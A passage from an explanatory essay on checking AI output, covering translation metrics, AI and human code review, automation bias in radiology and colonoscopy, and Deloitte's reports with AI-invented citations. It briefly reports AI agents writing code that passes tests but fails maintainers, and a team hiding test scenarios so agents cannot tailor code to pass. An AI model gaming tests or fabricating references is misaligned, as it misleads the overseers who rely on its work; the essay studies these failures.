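Even so, the pseudo-references were good enough for ranking systems. On the segments that also had a human translation, the researchers used chrF to rank 30 systems against each kind of reference, then compared each ranking with that of human judges. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the pseudo-references scored 0.83 and the human ones 0.82. But a system that writes some of the references has an advantage that averaging doesn't remove. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the pseudo-references, ranked first against them but only eighth in the human evaluation.

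### Using people to correct the scores

Evaluators can use a small sample of human scores to correct a metric's bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this method to comparisons between translation systems. Suppose system A leads system B by four points on a metric across 800 segments. On another 100 segments, which people also scored, A leads by five points on the metric but by only two in the human scores. The metric overstates A's lead by three points on that sample, so in the simplest version of the method the corrected estimate is 4 − 3 = 1 point.

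Without the human correction, a large number of automatic scores can create false confidence. When Gao and colleagues used only GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding the human correction raised this to about 95%.

This method can save a share of human annotation roughly equal to *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the metric's score differences and people's. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the work, and one with 0.7 saves about half. As metrics improve, they can therefore replace more of the human judgements in such comparisons, but evaluators still need some to measure the metrics' bias.

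An agency with one translated contract to release has a harder problem, because an accurate average doesn't show which sentence is wrong. WMT (2026) added a contest closer to the agency's needs, in which programs have to identify segments without errors. A paper from the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026) similarly combines the verdicts of several language models to decide whether a translation is free of major errors and can go out without post-editing. Such checks need not be expensive to run. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that fairly small open models were highly competitive at ranking translation systems and could also mark errors and suggest corrections.

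Suppose 20 of a contract's 500 sentences are wrong, and a program clears 90% of the correct sentences and 10% of the wrong ones. It clears 434, so a person reads only the other 66. Two wrong sentences go out unread, as many as a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would miss after reading all 500. But the person who reads the 66 will miss some errors too, and if one of the two unread sentences is the reversed cancellation clause, the harm to the agency may outweigh the time it saved.

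## Can a machine reviewer approve a machine's code?

A software team has an advantage over the agency with the contract because it can run the code it has to check. Automated tests give a program known inputs and compare its output with the expected results. A computer can repeat thousands of these tests after every change at almost no cost. Yet most companies and many open-source projects also want someone to read a change before it is added to the shared code. Whether an AI system can do that job depends on what the reader contributes beyond the tests.

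### A reset link that works twice

Suppose a website's owner asks an AI agent to let customers replace forgotten passwords. The agent's program emails the customer a link containing a long random code that is valid for an hour. When the customer opens the link and types a new password, the program looks up the code, confirms that it hasn't expired and saves the password. The agent also writes tests to check that a valid link changes the password and that links with expired or made-up codes fail, and all the tests pass.

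But the program never cancels the code after use. For the rest of the hour, anyone who finds the link, perhaps in a library computer's browser history, can set another password and take over the account. None of the tests used the same link twice. A reviewer who asks what the link is for will realise that it should work only once, for the person who requested it.

The fix takes one line of code, and the reviewer can add a test that uses a link twice and checks that the second attempt fails. From then on a computer runs the test, so reviewers don't have to remember to check for this problem.

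Single use is standard security advice for reset links, so an AI reviewer has a good chance of spotting the mistake too. It is less likely to know about a company plan to drop passwords next month, which would make the change unnecessary. The website may also already have code for one-time links, which it uses to confirm new email addresses. If the agent has written a second version, a programmer will eventually fix a fault in one and forget the other.

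Even the one-line repair can go wrong. Some companies' email systems open every incoming link to check for malware. If the program cancels the reset code when the page opens, instead of when the customer saves the new password, customers at those companies will always find their link already expired. A colleague who dealt with last year's complaints would remember this, but it may not be recorded in the source code.

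Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Programmers and managers there named finding defects as the main reason for reviewing. But of the 570 review comments the researchers classified, only about 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and 29% proposed improvements such as making the code easier to read. These counts are a crude guide to value, since one comment about the reset link could matter more than a hundred about variable names. The study also found that reviewers learn how their colleagues' code works. If one machine reviews another's code, the team may get the defect reports but have nobody who understands the program well enough to repair it.

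### More changes for the same reviewers

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0*. One developer used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as they had in the previous three years.

Waiting times can grow much faster than the number of changes. In a simple queue model with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from submission to approval is 1 / (*c* − *a*) days, where *c* is the number of changes the reviewers can handle per day and *a* is the number that arrive. If they can handle ten and eight arrive, a change takes half a day on average. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days, so 19% more changes quadruple the wait. Above ten, the queue grows until the reviewers start skimming or the team stops requiring review.

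Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests than teams that used it little, but their review times were 91% longer. The company profits when managers worry about such delays, and the teams may have differed in ways other than AI use. Since the heavy users still merged more, slower review had evidently not cancelled out the extra production.

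The share of AI-written changes that projects accept depends heavily on when somebody first looks at them. The newsletter AI Frontier's *Week 23, 2025* (2025) gives merge rates of 83.3% for 212,250 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 60.8% for 27,910 by Devin and 39.2% for 14,274 by GitHub Copilot. Codex users typically looked at the work in private and opened a pull request only if they liked it, so much of the checking happened before those pull requests were counted. Copilot opened a public draft when it started work. Some users also merge changes into their own projects, where no second person is involved.

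*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined a smaller set of 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, about 55% of those without further changes. The other merged requests needed revision first, so a high merge rate can include many pull requests that had to be corrected.

Evidence about defects after release is thinner. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals about how often their releases cause failures that need urgent repair. In its 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in release stability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was now associated with faster delivery, but still with lower stability. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of their teams and can't show which failures came from AI-written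 code.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported in December 2025 that pull requests written with AI contained about 1.7 times as many problems as those written by people. It compared 470 pull requests, using its own product to find the problems. Even if all the problems were real, the figure describes code before release, when reviewers could still have fixed them.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

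The Decoder reports that METR researchers Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, to measure how much automated tests miss. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would not have merged about half of those that passed.

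The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, the researchers divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores from the maintainers were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

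Maintainers rejected many changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the program or didn't solve the original problem, so the tests had missed faults in function as well as style.

The experiment disadvantaged the agents by giving them a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. The researchers think better instructions and feedback could fix many of the problems, and don't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better. Test scores had risen about ten points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant four points a year when the researchers counted only models that led the field at release.

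The maintainers approved 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so their decisions aren't a firm ground truth for judging machine reviewers. An AI reviewer that often disagreed with one maintainer might be no worse than a second maintainer. Professional translators also disagree about which words need correcting.

Tests can also fail good code. In a discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. For instance, a test might require the exact error message "Link expired" and fail a program that displays "This link has expired". This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed change for only one of those problems.

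Even when a program has many tests, people still have to choose which of a machine's changes to accept. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an unattended 11-hour run in which Google's model looked for ways to speed up a program with nearly 17,000 tests. People then reviewed the optimisations, released two and rejected four. The two released cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%, so the run was still worthwhile. Google published the account to promote the model, which makes the four rejections more informative than the speed-up.

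### What AI reviewers add

Companies have built models to find bugs in code at least since OpenAI's CriticGPT in 2024, and many now sell automated review. An AI reviewer typically reads the proposed change and some of the surrounding code, then comments on specific lines. Its comments arrive within minutes, so a programmer can fix simple mistakes before a colleague sees the change.

In *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2024), Cihan and colleagues studied the introduction of an automated review tool at the appliance maker Beko. The tool reviewed 1,568 of 4,335 pull requests across three projects. Programmers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, which suggests they found most of them worth addressing. But the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The trend varied between projects, so the tool may not have caused all of the delay, but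 extra comments, including trivial ones, take time to answer.

Some AI review comments are much more likely than others to lead to a change. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun et al., 2025) analysed more than 22,000 comments by AI reviewers in 178 open-source projects. Programmers more often acted on comments that were short, contained a piece of code and came from a review someone had requested.

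In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested review tools on 1,000 pull requests with manually verified problems, so they could see which defects the tools missed. The tools did poorly overall, but they were better at finding errors in what a program does than at finding other problems, such as code that would be hard to maintain. Combining several automated reviews of the same change raised scores by up to 44% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, so the reviews evidently didn't all make the same mistakes.

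In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether AI comments help human reviewers. They had 29 experts review programs, some with an AI-written review to start from and some without. The experts agreed with most of the problems the AI had raised. Those who started from its review reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. They also concentrated on the lines the AI had commented on instead of searching the rest of the code.

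In the reset-link example, an AI comment about a confusing variable name could draw the reviewer's attention away from the missing cancellation. Today's models would probably point out more of the serious problems, so a reviewer who followed their comments would miss fewer of them. A team could ask the human reviewer to read the change before seeing the AI's comments, but then the comments wouldn't save the reviewer time.

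To find faults, an AI reviewer also needs a standard to check the code against, such as the company's security rules. If it has only the request that the agent received, it may accept a link that works for a whole hour.

### Steering 88% of changes

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company concluded that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly end to end, and that humans remain involved even though AI is automating some components.

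The 88% measures how often people steered changes, not how often they checked them. Someone who tells an agent halfway through a task to use the existing code for one-time links has steered the change, but may never read the result. A person can also read a finished change line by line and approve it without having steered it. Nor does the figure show that the agents would have failed in all those cases if people had left them alone.

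OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures success at whole tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

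A training run can last for weeks on thousands of chips, and somebody has to notice when a chip fails or the model stops improving. This monitoring is a form of checking, and Udinmwen (2026) describes it that way in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Writing serving code is production. If checking were generally harder to automate than production, the figure for monitoring would be lower than the figure for serving code, but it is higher.

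Monitoring a training run is closer to a mechanical test than to code review. The system reports its speed and error rate as numbers, and an agent can compare them with what the researchers expect. A reviewer of serving code has to judge whether it will work with a large existing system and stay fast when millions of people use it. An agent could be very good at noticing that a run has crashed and still be unable to make that judgment. The contrast supports the view that machines take over checks when the facts are readily available, but it provides little evidence about whether they can approve code.

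The agents' reported success rates may also be too high or too low. The Rundown AI notes that the charts in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 41 clearly fail and 24 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%. Excluding these tasks also removes the ones that are hardest to check, and with them much of the evidence a study of verification needs.

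According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed human intervention at least once. This is compatible with the 35% that needed none in October. If 35 tasks in 100 succeed without help and another 40 succeed with it, people intervened in just over half of the successes.

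DeepMind's and OpenAI's figures are also compatible. DeepMind counts changes to code, many of which may be small, while OpenAI counts tasks that researchers have handed to an agent. If a researcher chooses a task, explains it and then leaves the agent alone, OpenAI would count no intervention, but DeepMind might well count the resulting change as steered by the researcher.

Evidence from a third company complicates the idea that people are slowing everything down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent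 further acceleration over the next year.

If human review were already a hard limit on AI research, Anthropic should have run into it, but the available evidence does not settle whether it has. The estimate of its progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the choice of benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to check, so progress on them could double even while review was slowing down other work.

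### Thousands of flaws waiting for a fix

In computer security, machines have largely taken over the search for errors, and people have become the constraint on fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix.

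Some of the remaining reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. If each report took two hours to confirm and repair, 4,866 of them would occupy only about five people for a year. But often only one or two volunteers with other jobs can safely change a particular library, and strangers can't easily do the work for them.

A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and make sure the repair doesn't break programs that depend on the library. False reports add a lot to this work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the others were AI-written nonsense, and the project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. Yet in autumn 2025, a researcher using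 AI tools sent curl a list of suspected bugs that led to about 50 real fixes, so the maintainers had to check AI reports rather than accept or dismiss them outright.

Machines can also write the repairs. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. The backlog is therefore mostly due to a shortage of people with the authority and knowledge to accept patches. Attaching a patch to each report would save the maintainer some work, but it would also give them another machine-written change to review.

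### Merging without a human reader

Some teams do merge changes that nobody has read. Long before coding agents, programmers used tools such as GitHub's Dependabot, which opens a pull request when an outside library has a new version. Many projects merge these pull requests automatically if the update is minor and the tests pass. Some wait a few days first, in case someone discovers that the new version is malicious. Automatic merging works here because the changes are all of one kind and a programmer can easily undo them.

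In February 2026, OpenAI described how a few of its engineers had spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Agents produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests and did almost all of the reviewing. People could review the changes but didn't have to. Automated rules enforced the program's structure, for instance by limiting which parts could depend on which others. The team reasoned that with so many changes, it was better to correct mistakes afterwards than to wait for a person to review each change. That is easier to accept for an internal product than for one that stores the public's passwords.

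StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems, described a stricter arrangement in the same month. The rules of its three-person AI team forbid people to write or review code. Instead, the team writes scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do, and hides them from the coding agents so that the agents can't tailor the code to pass. The agents' software runs against imitations of services such as Slack, and a language model judges how well the results would satisfy a user.

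People on this team still do verification work, but before the code exists. A scenario in which a customer tries a reset link twice would catch the flaw every time, if somebody had thought to write it. Where someone can write an exact specification, a machine-checked proof could offer a stronger guarantee. Neither would satisfy the Linux kernel's maintainers, whose rules require a person to review all AI-generated code and sign for it.

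A team can decide which code changes need human review with the same calculation a lawyer can use to decide whether to check a citation. If a review costs $60 and catches a fault in 2% of changes, it pays for itself only if such a fault would cost more than $3,000 on average. A stolen account might cost that much but a misplaced button won't, so a sensible rule would let agents merge page layout changes and send anything involving logins or payments to a person.

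Many companies also limit the damage by releasing a change to a small share of users first and automatically restoring the previous version if crashes or complaints rise. This works for faults that quickly show up in those measurements. The password reset link that works twice causes no crash, and a thief's use of it is recorded as a successful password change by the customer.

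## Do people catch the errors that machines make?

Having a person review every change to the login code protects customers only if that person notices the faults. Long before machines wrote code, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could do this kind of work well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about operators in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Engineers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the computer and take over when it failed.

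Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and that they lose the skill to take over because the computer does the daily work that kept them in practice. She worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had learned during years of manual control, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can't check it by working out the right answer. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

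A reviewer of contracts or code changes has an easier job than a plant operator because she can stop and look things up. But like the operator, she sees output that is nearly always right. If she misses most of the errors, her approval mainly determines who is blamed for them.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Sánchez describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system, but the researchers chose the ratings themselves. To build trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

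| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. Junior accountants' greater willingness to accept doubtful suggestions fits the same pattern. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion. No patient's health was at stake, and real screening systems are wrong far less often. The lower error rate may not necessarily make real radiologists more careful, since people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

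Warnings may not do much to help people catch a machine's errors. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

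An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people search less carefully where a machine has marked nothing. The same could happen to programmers who read an AI's comments before reviewing the code.

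### Two hours in front of a dial

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth for her claim that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. His numbers show a less drastic decline. Most of it came early, and after two hours the volunteers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps.

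Attention may also fade less in ordinary checking work. In English breast screening, the two readers usually worked through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so both could be tired by the end. A trial published in 2016, involving almost 1.2 million women, had the second reader work through some batches in reverse. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when their orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same. Revising a translation is more like reading mammograms than watching a dial, because each sentence, like each mammogram, is new and needs a decision.

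### Errors that are too rare to expect

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't tired and have no machine to rely on. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that looked a little like airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

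Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected that many of these misses happened because people pressed "no" by habit after hundreds of empty images and noticed the tool a moment too late. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then repeated the test with more realistic images of luggage, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

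The effect also appeared in a hospital. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast screening service's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

As machines improve, their errors get rarer, so checkers will probably miss a larger share of them. The finished work can still get better, because there are fewer errors to miss. Suppose a machine translation has 200 wrong sentences and a reviser misses 12% of them, which leaves 24. If a better machine gets only ten sentences wrong and the reviser misses 30% of them, three remain.

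### Doctors checking a language model's drafts

Many American hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor can edit before sending. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 invented messages with AI-written replies. Four of the replies contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

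The patients were fictitious, and the physicians might have been more careful with real ones, or less careful at the end of a long clinic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that Biro's physicians missed omissions about as often as false statements.

Training doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

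People can also reject good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians used the model as a reference, not to review its answers, and nobody measured why they gained so little. But the result raises the possibility that a human reviewer could make a strong system's answers worse by overruling correct ones.

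Doctors also don't simply approve whatever a machine gives them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. Ignoring a draft avoids its errors but also loses the time it was supposed to save.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

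During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors who got used to this help became worse at finding adenomas without it.

At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 done without it in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

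A bigger worry than chance is that something besides the AI changed between the two periods. The researchers didn't assign procedures at random to the period before or after, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors may also have chosen to use the AI for some kinds of patient and not others. Venet Osmani, a researcher in medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

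A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
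|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. Only the inexperienced doctors did better with the AI.

Both studies can be right. Budzyń's team measured unassisted procedures while the doctors were still using AI in others, whereas the Norwegian team measured them after AI use had ended. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on a system that didn't help them, and so had no habit to lose. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline among them.

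### The invented book in Deloitte's report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The contract was worth A$440,000 and the resulting report was 237 pages long, according to the Associated Press (2025). The review was itself verification work, since Deloitte was checking whether the system followed the law and the department's policy.

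Australia's Department of Finance (2025) has released a letter in which Deloitte explains what went wrong. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. The firm had trained them to compare AI output with its sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but in Deloitte's words "not all were identified".

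The client had a chance to catch the errors too. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that three days before the report's final date, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues". Nine of the 12 items were about broken links in the footnotes. Checking whether links work is mechanical, and it misses a reference to an invented book if the reference has no link.

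Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed at a glance that the report cited a book he had never heard of by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, and that the book seemed outside her field. He found up to 20 errors. The report also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

Deloitte first told the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Its corrections replaced six citations of the invented book with citations of the same real chapter. Because the chapter could replace a book that didn't exist, the writers had probably not based those passages on either. Rudge said the report used academics' work as "tokens of legitimacy".

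The released documents include a later check of each reference, with notes such as "Unable to find". At five minutes each, looking up 150 references would take about 12 hours, a tiny part of an A$440,000 contract. It isn't clear whether Deloitte's reviewers looked for the sources and were fooled, which would be closer to automation bias, or never looked.

Letters the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that it asked for A$97,587 back, about 22% of the price. The department also disputed Deloitte's statement that the firm had explained the cause of the errors, saying that nobody had mentioned AI. Deloitte repaid the money but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

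Another case followed in October 2026, when Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund on a A$166,000 study of merging three universities (Stanciuc 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). This study too contained invented references, and an appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they added up to A$659 million, an error that a spreadsheet would have caught. These cases can't show how often human review fails, because nobody hears about the invented references that reviewers remove in time.

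### The case against relying on human oversight

In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Worse, in his view, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use, and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to the staff who oversee them. Green wants agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and to produce evidence that people can oversee it.

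Hundreds of American hospitals used a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a system's overall accuracy. Checking every alert carefully also wouldn't show them which patients the system missed.

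Elish's "moral crumple zone" is about who gets blamed after a failure. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Much of the public blame fell on them. Elish argues that blaming them hid the role of a design that had left them with little practice and then required their skill without warning, much as Bainbridge had feared.

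Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, so organisations learn to produce records that are easy to audit. The audit then reassures outsiders whether or not the work is good. Power called such checks "rituals of verification". Deloitte's footnotes fit this description because they made the report look checkable to readers who were unlikely to check it.

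The experiments support part of the sceptics' case, since human reviewers miss many errors. But a physician who catches three errors in ten still protects some patients. Review does harm when an organisation relies on it to catch more errors than it does. Suppose a hospital accepts a system that makes 100 errors a month because it believes its doctors will catch 90. If they catch only 30, then 70 errors reach patients instead of 10, and the hospital might have rejected the system had it known.

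### Ways to make human checking better

An organisation can measure how much its reviewers miss by planting errors. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that it was a test. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a long translation, and the reviser finds 14 of them along with 35 real ones. She has caught 70% of the planted errors, so the text probably had about 35 / 0.7 = 50 real errors, and about 15 of them remain. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The editor must also remove the six planted errors that the reviser missed.

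Planted errors may improve checking as well as measure it. In 2007 Wolfe's group found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted should reduce that problem, since they can still see how rarely the machine itself is wrong.

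Another method is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, while others had to decide first, wait, or ask for the suggestion. The second group followed wrong suggestions less often, but the designs that helped most were also the least popular.

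In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students made their own decisions before seeing the AI's verdict. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, consulting the AI improves accuracy overall if it is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. The loss looks much smaller than in Dratsch's experiment, but the tasks differed, so deciding first may not be the reason. Deciding first also saves less time, as it does in code review.

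The evidence for rotating people is mixed. Mackworth's volunteers showed no decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, but changing the order of the mammograms in England made no difference. Rotation might do more to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and an endoscopy clinic could switch off its AI one day a week. If the Polish decline was real and the Norwegian explanation is right, regular breaks from the AI might prevent it, though neither study tested this.

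Selective routing has the strongest evidence. In the MASAI trial, sending only the highest-risk mammograms to two radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings. Routing also changes how common cancer is in each group of mammograms. Suppose 6.4 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, and the 10% of women with the highest risk scores include 70% of those cases. About one mammogram in 22 in that group would show cancer, compared with one in 156 overall, so radiologists should be less likely to miss it. Only about one in 470 of the remaining mammograms would show cancer, so radiologists may be more likely to miss it in that group. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the related concern that sorting cases may subconsciously change how readily radiologists call an image suspicious.

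Organisations can also assign checking to people who know the subject. Rudge recognised the invented book immediately because he knew the author's field, while Deloitte's reviewers and the department's staff had let it through. An hour's review by a welfare lawyer before publication would probably have improved the report more than another general read-through.

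## How well language models check what they can produce

Language models don't get tired or bored, so they are obvious candidates for the checking that people do badly. But a model that has learned a false claim will probably use it both to write an answer and to check one, and a second model trained on similar text may have learned the same claim.

The verifier–generator gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct outputs and how well a checker tells correct outputs from wrong ones. The checker can be the model that produced the output, another model or a person, and a gap with one checker is weak evidence of a gap with another.

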